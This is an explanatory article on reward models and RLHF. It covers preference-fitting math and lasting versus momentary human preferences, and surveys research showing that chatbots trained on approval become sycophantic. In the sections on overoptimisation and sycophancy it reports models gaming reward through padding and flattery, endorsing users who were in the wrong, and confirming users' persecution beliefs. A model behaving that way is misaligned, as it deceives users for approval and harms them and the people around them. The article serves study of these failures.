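# Reward models for lasting human preferences, feelings and moral judgement

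## What is a reward model, and how does it learn from people?

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's behaviour, and developers use the score to train that system. For a chatbot, the reward model takes a question and a candidate answer and produces one number, which is higher for answers that people would be more likely to choose. Developers need reward models because nobody has written a formula for a clear explanation or a considerate reply, but most people can compare two replies and say which they prefer. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) points out that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both depend heavily on human judgements of this kind.

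The training is a form of reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. A program acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The program chooses its actions using a policy, which gives a probability to every available action in each situation. In a video game, the situation is the picture on the screen, the action is a press of a button and the reward is points. In a chatbot, the language model is the policy, the user's message (the prompt) is the situation and the answer is the action.

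Some of this vocabulary is misleading. "Reward" comes from psychologists' work on animal learning, where it meant a scale of how good an action is. "Value" is more confusing because it has two meanings. In reinforcement learning, a value is a numerical forecast of future reward, so an accurate "value function" need not have anything to do with morality. In discussions of AI and ethics, a value is a moral principle. Lambert and colleagues observe that this double use complicates the literature on human feedback.

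Unlike games, most tasks that people care about do not come with a reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It is unclear how to write this goal as a function of the robot's sensors, and a crude stand-in often produces behaviour that scores well but satisfies no one. The researchers instead learned the reward function from people. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and marked the better clip, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to write a reward for by hand.

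### From two answers to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the whole procedure of fitting a reward model to people's choices and then training the AI system to score well on it. With language models, it usually starts from a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating written examples.

Developers give that model a prompt and draw two answers, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Lambert uses the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer explains Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff". A person picks the first, and the record of that choice is a preference label. A second language model can also make the choice, which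 is cheaper than using a person.

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the best-documented early case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so about 33,000 prompts produced many comparisons. To build the reward model, the team removed a language model's final layer, which predicts the next word, and trained the model to output a single number as the answer's score.

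What links that number to the labels is a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess, in which the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. Fitting the scorer means adjusting it until the labels that people actually gave become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the logistic loss, averaged over all the pairs:

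$$L = -\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

Suppose the scorer rates A 1.2 higher than B. Then $e^{-1.2}$ is about 0.30, and 1 divided by 1.30 gives a 77% chance that a judge prefers A. If the labeller chose A, the loss is $-\ln 0.77$, or about 0.26, and training pushes the two scores further apart. If the labeller chose B, the loss is $-\ln 0.23$, or about 1.46, and training pushes the scores towards each other more than three times as hard. Over many labels on similar pairs, the pushes balance when the gap matches the share of judges who choose A, so a gap of 1.2 means that about 77 out of 100 judges choose A.

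A reward model's predictions and training loss depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes neither. Because the scale has no natural zero, Ouyang and colleagues had to choose one, and they set the average score of their contractors' own written answers to 0. One answer can therefore score higher than another without either being acceptable.

In the InstructGPT work, labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models matched the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time, so they predicted a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller would have. They still mispredicted more than a quarter of choices, partly because of slips and partly because labellers really disagreed. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming that a judge answers at random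 10% of the time. This would lower the 77% above to 74% and cap the predicted probability at 95%, however wide the gap in scores.

### Training the policy, with a brake

With the scorer in hand, developers go back to the language model. It answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. No human looks at these answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

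$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average score of answers $y$ to prompts $x$. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from answers that the starting model tends to give, and its scores become unreliable for text unlike anything the labellers saw. It also stops the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

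The objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. A smaller $\beta$ therefore amplifies differences in reward. For the same gap of 1.2, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A against B by 3.3 when $\beta$ is 1, and by about 163,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. At the lower value, the policy nearly always favours A over B, even though 23 judges in 100 did not share that preference.

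The procedure is very good at producing answers that labellers like. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues said they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and did not claim to have captured human values more broadly.

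Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. They rearranged the objective's exact solution to show that an answer's reward equals $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because the Bradley–Terry formula uses the difference in reward between answers to the same prompt. Developers can then put the policy's own probabilities into the logistic loss and train directly on the labels, raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the longer procedure. The policy still contains an implicit reward model, and DPO with this loss keeps all the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry formula.

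### What the formula assumes

Giving each answer a single score assumes that one scale fits everyone. If half the labellers always prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one and the other half always prefer the gentle one, the pooled share is 50%. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is then zero, just as it would be if no labeller could choose between the answers. A single scale also forces the predictions to be consistent. If A scores 1.2 above B and B scores 1.2 above C, then A must score 2.4 above C, and the model predicts that people will choose A over C 92% of the time, whether or not they do.

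The formula also treats each choice as a judgement of an answer's whole worth, though the labeller sees only the text. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked labellers to mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how people would later use the text. The gap also measures how reliably judges pick an answer, which can differ greatly from how much the choice matters. If 99% of judges prefer the version without a spelling mistake, the gap is 4.6. If a piece of financial advice would ruin the person who took it, but only 60% of judges notice enough to prefer the alternative, the gap is 0.4. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta required a wider gap where labellers had expressed a stronger preference when it trained Llama 2, but dropped this term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing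 gains.

Finally, the formula assumes that reading an answer doesn't change the labeller's preferences. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick doubt this even for paid labelling, where a person's preferences may shift over a long run of examples that the training treats as independent. The assumption seems even weaker for someone who talks to the same system every day for a year.

Lambert goes further in *Lecture 8* of the same course. Representing preferences by one number is usually justified by a 1947 theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which requires, among other things, that preferences be complete and transitive. He argues that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on framing, are sometimes circular and have many dimensions. This is probably too strong as a verdict on the method, since a formula can predict choices usefully even when its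 assumptions are false, and the InstructGPT results suggest that this one does. But his argument is a fair reason not to treat the score as a measurement of what is good for someone.

### Scalar scorers, written judgements and rubrics

The scorer described so far, a language model that outputs a single number, is called a scalar reward model. It was still the standard design when *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) described it alongside two alternatives, the implicit reward of DPO and generative reward models. The survey reports that DPO's implicit reward is generally a weaker scorer than a scalar reward model.

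A generative reward model is a language model that writes a short comparison of candidate answers before giving a verdict. Developers give it the prompt, the answers and instructions for judging them, then use the verdict, or the probability the model assigned to it, as the reward. People can check the reasons given in the comparison, but those reasons may not be what produced the verdict. According to Lambert's textbook, these judges perform worse than scalar models on tests of reward models, but the evidence is mostly from 2024 and 2025, so the order may have changed. The instructions matter as much as the design. One widely used set tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard length and the order of the answers, but doesn't mention what happens to the reader afterwards.

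A rubric-based reward model makes such criteria explicit by breaking the judgement into a written checklist, often with weights. A language model checks each item, and the results are added up. For a question about leaving a job, the items might include "asks about savings", "mentions notice periods" and "does not pretend to know how the person will feel". Rafailov and colleagues mention an earlier version of this idea, in which people supplied a text rubric and a language model produced preference labels from it. A rubric can include considerations that a quick comparison would miss, including moral ones. But someone has to think of them and weigh them, and the language model can still misjudge whether an answer meets them.

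When answers are clearly right or wrong, as in school mathematics, developers can train an outcome reward model to predict correctness without using human preferences. This doesn't work for questions like whether someone should have forgiven a friend, because they have no answer key.

### Proxies, and what they leave out

A reward score is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. RLHF makes two such substitutions, either of which can fail. The score stands in for what labellers would choose, and their choices stand in for what is good.

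The familiar failure is overoptimisation, which means training so hard against a proxy that its score rises while the thing it stands for gets worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes it as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise for it. If labellers tend to pick the longer of two answers because longer ones are usually more thorough, padding will also raise the score. Training will then make the policy's answers longer and, past some point, worse. Sycophancy, or unmerited agreement and praise, can arise in the same way. The drift penalty is partly meant to limit overoptimisation, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) traced in experiments how quality rises and then falls as optimisation continues.

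A reward model that predicted labellers' choices perfectly would eliminate overoptimisation with respect to those choices, but the choices would still differ from what is good in two ways.

A preference label records momentary approval, which is how a person rates an answer during the exchange or just after it. In InstructGPT, a training episode ends once the response to a prompt has received a reward. If the prompt asks whether to lend a brother one's savings, the labeller rates the response in a minute or so, but the loan goes well or badly over years. The data won't include a lasting preference, one that the person still holds after living with the consequences, unless someone goes back and asks.

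The other gap is between what pleases the user and what is right. A user who wants help telling a business partner a convincing lie may rate the help highly, while the partner, whom the lie wrongs, gives no rating. Waiting does not close this gap, because the user may be just as glad of the lie ten years later.

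## What separates a lasting preference from a momentary one?

A researcher who goes back to find out someone's lasting preference has to decide what to measure. She could ask how the person felt from day to day, how they look back on the whole period, or what they would have chosen if they had known how things would turn out, and these questions can get conflicting answers.

A man might write to a chatbot late at night because his partner of four years has been distant for months and he wants to hear that they will be fine. The chatbot could reply that many couples go through such phases and that she is probably just tired. Or it could tell him, kindly, that this sounds serious and that he should ask her whether she wants to stay. That night, he would probably rate the first reply higher.

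### Feelings as they happen, and as people remember them

Economists usually infer how much something is worth to people from what they choose. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call this decision utility and distinguish it from experienced utility, which is how pleasant or painful the thing feels. They imagine a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters, even though one hurts him. A preference label records decision utility, so his label wouldn't reflect the shock.

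Total utility is the sum of how a person feels at each moment of an experience. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) give the example of painful daily injections, where a course of nine involves more suffering than a course of seven because it adds the pain of two more injections. Remembered utility is the person's overall verdict afterwards. People seem to reach that verdict by something close to the peak-end rule, which averages the most intense moment and the final one and mostly ignores how long the experience lasted.

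In the best-known test, reported in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 students hold one hand in painfully cold water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 seconds more while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one plus another 30 seconds of discomfort. Among the 21 students whose discomfort had clearly fallen at the end, 17 chose the longer trial. The researchers called the choice a mistake because they did not believe that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have chosen to stay in the water.

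The same pattern appears in medicine. Kahneman and colleagues report that colonoscopy patients' overall ratings of the procedure had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of their worst and final pain, but only 0.03 with the procedure's length. In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer than necessary for a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but those patients rated the whole procedure as less bad.

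The peak-end rule is only approximate. The cold-water researchers thought duration would matter when an episode was much longer or shorter than people expected. Kemp, Burt and Furneaux later found that happiness during the most memorable 24 hours of a holiday predicted people's overall memory of it better than the peak and the end did.

Total and remembered utility can rank the two replies in opposite orders. Suppose the relationship will end either way, the frank reply only makes it end 20 weeks sooner, and the man's distress is rated each week from 0 to 10. If the chatbot reassures him, he has 20 uneasy weeks at 4, then four weeks at 9 after the break-up, then 20 weeks of recovery in which his distress falls steadily from 7 to 2. If it is frank, the relationship ends at once, he goes through the same 24 weeks of distress and recovery, and he stays at 2 afterwards.

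| | Reassuring reply | Frank reply |
|---|---|---|
| Total distress after 24 weeks | 116 | 126 |
| Average of worst and latest week, after 24 weeks | 9 | 5.5 |
| Total distress after 44 weeks | 206 | 166 |
| Average of worst and latest week, after 44 weeks | 5.5 | 5.5 |

At 24 weeks, reassurance scores better on the total and frankness scores better on the peak-end average. At 44 weeks, frankness scores better on the total, but the two tie on the peak-end average, even though reassurance has caused him 40 more points of distress. A developer who wants to train on feelings therefore has to choose a time horizon as well as a way of combining the moments.

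Because of peak-end memory, a chatbot can also easily earn better ratings by ending every difficult conversation with a compliment. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, similarly asks whether doctors should add pain to a procedure if doing so would make the patient remember it more favorably.

### Wanting something without liking it

In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) argue that wanting and liking depend on different brain systems, so people can seek something out without enjoying it. Liking is the pleasure that something gives. Wanting, in their sense, is a pull towards it. This pull depends on the chemical messenger dopamine, and a cue such as the sight of a drug can trigger it.

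Much of the early evidence came from rats. After researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions, the rats no longer ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord. But when researchers put a sweet solution in the rats' mouths, the animals still made the facial movements that normally go with enjoying it. Suppressing dopamine in people likewise reduces how much they want a reward but not how much they like it.

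Wanting can also persist without liking. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a dose too weak to feel or another for salt water. The users said both were worthless, yet they pressed the cocaine button more. According to Robinson and Berridge's theory, repeated drug use makes the wanting system of vulnerable people more reactive for months or years, while their liking for the drug stays the same or declines.

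It is less clear how far this extends beyond drugs. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, treats a gap between wanting and liking as unusual, found mostly where something has disturbed the dopamine system. The man who asks for reassurance may simply enjoy it. But if he returns every night and the relief fades sooner each time, his visits show only that he wants it. Someone would have to ask him how he feels to find out whether he still likes it. Researchers have begun to measure wanting and liking separately in people who use chatbots.

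### Wanting to want, and wanting with better information

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about desires. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) give the example of someone who wants to want to concentrate on work, meaning that they want that desire to be the one that moves them.

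Frankfurt compares two addicts who each want the drug and also want not to take it. The unwilling addict wants the second desire to determine what he does. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which desire prevails, as notes from Pomona College explain. Both may take the drug equally often, so a record of their behaviour would not be enough to distinguish them.

If a man keeps asking for reassurance but wishes each night that he could stop, a frank reply serves the desire he endorses. Endorsing that desire doesn't make it wiser than his desire for reassurance, because he may be ashamed of needing comfort only because his father taught him that men shouldn't need it.

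Other accounts are based on what people would want if they knew more. The economist John Harsanyi separated manifest preferences, which show in behaviour, from true preferences, which people would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a fit state to choose. By this test, a patient who asks for penicillin without knowing she is allergic to it does not truly prefer it.

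Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, asks what a fully informed and rational version of a person would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a sick traveller who craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton asks what the informed version would want for the actual person, rather than for himself, because full information could change someone so much that the two would want very different things. If a labourer's informed counterpart has mastered mathematics and longs to prove theorems, that longing is little evidence of what would be good for the labourer.

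Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, applied a similar idea to all of humanity in 2004. He proposed that a powerful AI should follow our "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. In his simplest example, someone picks box A because they think it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's sense, they want box B.

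In the chatbot case, the reply an informed version of the man would want depends on facts that neither he nor the chatbot has. If his partner has decided to leave, his informed self would probably want him to get the frank reply. If she has withdrawn because she is waiting for a medical result, the reassuring reply is closer to the truth. If he has an exam in the morning, his informed self might want him to sleep first and hear the truth afterwards. Yudkowsky's standard may not settle which reply is better, because it covers everyone's wishes, including the partner's, and those may conflict.

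In practice, nobody has these informed preferences, so nobody can label them. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025), which criticises Railton's account, summarises it as the view that what is good for someone rests on natural facts that are independent of opinion. A labeller can't look those facts up. Critics also doubt that one person could hold vivid knowledge of every life they might lead, or that their preferences would be the same whatever order they learned about those lives in. Hindsight feedback is a modest substitute, because it gives a real evaluator some of the missing information.

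### How a preference can reverse as time passes

A person's preference can also reverse without any new information, simply because a reward has come closer. Psychologists often describe this with hyperbolic discounting, in which the present value of a reward is

$$V = \frac{A}{1+kD}$$

where $A$ is the size of the reward, $D$ is the delay and $k$ measures impatience. Let $k$ be 1 per day, which is very steep but keeps the arithmetic simple. A reward of 6 now is worth 6, and a reward of 10 tomorrow is worth 10/2, or 5, so the person takes the 6. Thirty days earlier, the same two rewards were worth 6/31, or 0.19, and 10/32, or 0.31, so the person preferred to wait for the 10. The preference switches half a day before the smaller reward arrives.

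This could not happen if people discounted by a fixed proportion per day. Each extra day of delay would then shrink both values by the same proportion, so whichever reward was worth more up close would also be worth more from a distance.

The label a developer collects therefore depends on when the person is asked. A month before the bad night, the man might have said he would want a friend to be honest with him, and at midnight he chooses comfort. He will often return to the earlier preference, but the reversal alone does not show that it is the real one, since someone planning ahead can underestimate how bad the night will be.

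### Two selves and one record of behaviour

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, examine what happens when one record of behaviour reflects both an impulsive self and a reflective self. They start with a party host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly all the crisps. The guest may love crisps and want more, or may hope somebody takes the bowl away.

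In their model, a user looks at a stream of items, such as posts or videos. Each item is worth $v$ on average to the reflective self and costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, there is a probability $q$ that the reflective self still has something to gain from continuing. There is also a probability $p$ that the item hooks the impulsive self, which moves on to the next one before the reflective self can decide. The researchers call $p$ "moreishness". Once the reflective self has had enough, the user remains stuck until an item fails to hook. The expected length of a session, $T$, and its expected benefit to the reflective self, $S$, are

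$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session the user wanted and the second covers the overrun. If $S$ would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app and both quantities are zero.

If $v$ is 6 and $W$ is 1, then with $q$ at 0.9 and $p$ at 0.5, the average session is 11 items long and the benefit is 49. If the two probabilities are swapped, the average session is still 11 items, but the benefit falls to 1 because the user wanted only two of them. The swap leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, so the platform can't tell from session lengths which kind of content it is serving, however many sessions it logs.

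If the platform then makes the second kind of content slightly more moreish, raising $p$ to about 0.91, sessions grow to 12 items and the benefit drops to zero. Any further increase makes the user quit, so the platform sees usage climb steadily and then suddenly stop. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, engagement is always highest at the setting where the user gains nothing from visiting.

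The platform in the model fails its users even though its only goal is to benefit them, because it treats their behaviour as evidence of what they want. Engagement can also be misleading when users aren't hooked but the content takes longer to deliver less, as when instructional material is stretched into a series of videos where one short video would have been enough, or a chatbot spreads an answer over five messages.

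Engagement data can still be useful, because maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using satisfaction surveys to check. If the changes that lengthen sessions also raise reported satisfaction, the platform can rely more on its behavioural data. Such surveys collect remembered utility, so the peak-end rule probably distorts them too.

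The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. It gives no weight to the impulsive self's enjoyment, and a hedonist would object to that. Like the Bradley–Terry formula, it also assumes that using the system doesn't change the user's preferences.

### Can people predict how they will feel?

If behaviour is ambiguous, a developer could ask people which reply they expect to be glad of in six months. Psychologists call such predictions affective forecasts, and many studies have found them inaccurate. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) point to two causes. People underestimate how far they will adapt to new circumstances, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about, which is known as the focusing illusion.

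In 1998, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked students in relationships how happy they would be two months after a break-up. The students expected to be less happy than students who had been through a break-up actually were. Someone who overestimates how unhappy a break-up would make them will overrate a reply that helps them avoid the subject.

Linda Levine and colleagues replied in 2012 that part of the error came from the questions. Most people asked to predict how they would feel in general took this to mean how they would feel while thinking about the event, but researchers later asked about their general mood without mentioning it. When both questions were about the event itself, an election result or an exam grade, people predicted the intensity of their feelings accurately. Timothy Wilson and Gilbert answered in 2013 that Levine's review had left out many studies that did not have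 this flaw and still found overestimation.

Despite this dispute, people's forecasts of their feelings still have some value if developers are clear about what they are asking. "How will you feel about the break-up?" is a different question from "How happy will you be in March?", and there is stronger evidence that people make errors when answering the second.

### What each theory of well-being would have a model score

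Hedonists hold that well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. They would have a reward model predict total utility, perhaps from mood reports that people give at random moments over several months. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, however, apply their measure of total utility only where a separate value judgement has already made feelings the relevant criterion.

According to desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, and stronger desires count for more. A reward model built on this view would have to score whether what someone wanted actually happened. If a man wants his partner to love him, false reassurance does not fulfil his desire, even if he believes it for the rest of his life. Desire theorists disagree about whether it matters how long someone holds a desire, so the theory alone does not rank a lasting preference above a brief,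 intense one.

Objective-list theories name things that are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. Such a list is easy to turn into a rubric. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) sorts the long-term risks of AI use under four facets of well-being: cognitive capacity, social health, affective well-being, and identity and agency. A developer could write items for each, such as whether the man came away with an accurate picture of his situation and whether he talked to his partner. But someone could do well on every item except the one about feelings and still be miserable.

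Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, avoid choosing between theories of well-being. They define it broadly, as how far an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over the longer term, and propose measuring things like reduced regret and progress towards goals. Their examples show why momentary feeling is not enough. A woman in labour can be in great pain and extremely happy, and a smoker can enjoy a habit he despises. This is a sensible way to start, because the theories agree about many ordinary cases. They disagree about a comforting falsehood that someone would never discover. A hedonist would score it highly, but a desire theorist would not, nor would an objective-list theorist whose list includes knowledge. Measuring regret would not settle the disagreement, because the person would never learn there was anything to regret.

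## Does training on immediate approval work against people's longer-term interests?

Training a chatbot on immediate approval harms its users only if the answers people like at once differ from those that benefit them later, reward models learn to score the pleasing answers higher, and training on those scores leaves people worse off than they would be without it. Large studies published since 2025 give fairly good evidence that approval and later benefit diverge in some kinds of conversation. There is less evidence about what reward models learn from such conversations, and very little direct evidence that the training causes lasting harm.

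Denton and colleagues at Google call the problem "alignment myopia", meaning that developers focus on immediate preferences and give too little attention to later consequences. For each of their four areas of well-being, they compare AI's immediate benefits with what people may lose by using it regularly.

| Area of life | What people may gain at once | What regular use may cost them |
|---|---|---|
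| Cognitive capacity | Less mental effort, faster work | Weaker critical thinking, memory and expertise |
| Social health | Companionship, advice about relationships | Weaker social skills, less patience with other people |
| Affective well-being | Comfort at any hour | Emotional dependence, lower resilience |
| Identity and agency | A private place to explore who one is | Less trust in one's own judgement |

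Denton and colleagues cite a study that followed cancer specialists for a year. AI made the specialists more productive at first, but their expertise gradually eroded. Denton and colleagues collected no data of their own, and they do not blame such losses on alignment alone. A doctor could lose skills by relying on a perfectly accurate tool that was never trained on ratings. Most of the experiments that measure approval are about relationships and feelings rather than expertise.

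### Do people approve of answers that serve them badly?

Much of this research is about sycophancy. Earlier studies mostly counted how often a model agreed with a false statement, such as "Nice is the capital of France". *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked at whether a model endorses what the user has done, which is harder to check.

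Researchers tested 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On about 3,000 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. In one case described by The Decoder, a technology news site, someone had hung rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top-voted reply on Reddit said that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then in wide use, replied that the person's intention to clean up was commendable.

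Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with either a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Most of the effects were two to three times as large in the experiments with imagined quarrels. When participants wrote messages to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

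Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality, and they were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. In one experiment, some participants believed a human had written the reply and others believed an AI had. Those who believed an AI had written it trusted the writer less, but the reply changed their view of the quarrel just as much.

These experiments measured intentions, usually within minutes, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised or were glad they had. They also had no neutral reply for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement, so part of the difference may come from the effect of criticism. A user's refusal to apologise first hurts the person waiting for the apology. Whether it also hurts the user depends on what happens to the relationship.

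*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants in total, including a three-week study whose sample matched the US census. By the end of the three weeks, users of sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their interactions with other people. These were self-reports, so people's standards may have changed rather than their friendships.

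When Ibrahim and colleagues let participants choose among several styles of AI, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. A preference label doesn't record such reasons, so a reward model trained on these choices couldn't distinguish an answer people found wise from one they found comforting.

### What happens over four weeks

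Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether the appeal of a friendly chatbot lasts. They used a steering vector to make five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B model. A steering vector is a pattern of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity as it writes. Adding this one made the model joke, simulate emotion and talk about itself as a friend might, and subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The versions were otherwise the same, so the researchers could attribute differences in people's reactions to how friendly the model was.

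The team randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of the versions. Each participant talked to it for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal and emotional matters or about UK policy. After each conversation, they rated the chatbot from 0 to 100.

In the first session, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people came to find the friendly versions less engaging and the distant ones more engaging, at about the same rate.

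Attachment to the friendly versions grew over the month, even though people felt less and less understood. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when their conversations ended, which the researchers used as a measure of separation distress. It was 6 points higher on average for the friendly versions and rose faster for them. The increase came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect the approaching end of the study.

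This resembles a much milder form of the split between wanting and liking that Robinson and Berridge describe in addiction. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and 45% came to both want and like it more. Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a distant one, one additional person would come to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

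The study provides direct evidence that first impressions overstate lasting appeal. But people still rated the friendly versions higher at the end of the month. A reward model fitted to ratings from the twentieth session would therefore still have scored those versions higher, though by a smaller margin. Asking people the same question four weeks later would have reduced the bias but not removed it.

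The question participants were asked made a bigger difference. They rated the friendly versions of the chatbot no more helpful than the others at any point in the month. A developer who collected only helpfulness ratings would have had no reason to make this model friendlier. This may not apply to flattery, since Cheng and colleagues' participants judged the sycophantic replies to be better quality.

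### Do the same patterns appear in ordinary use?

Experiments can establish causes, but they usually involve short conversations and careful supervision. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that could disempower users by giving them false beliefs, replacing their value judgements with the AI's or leading them to act against their own values.

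A language model read the conversations and graded this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe type was a risk of distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would produce about 76,000 such conversations. In one pattern, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' suspicions that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

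To find out whether users liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. But the share was well below average when users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, with one user saying "it wasn't me".

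The ratings became more informative once users had seen the consequences and recognised them as bad. Users who still believed a falsehood had no reason to complain. The same problem arises when someone never discovers a comforting lie, but here it appears in real feedback data.

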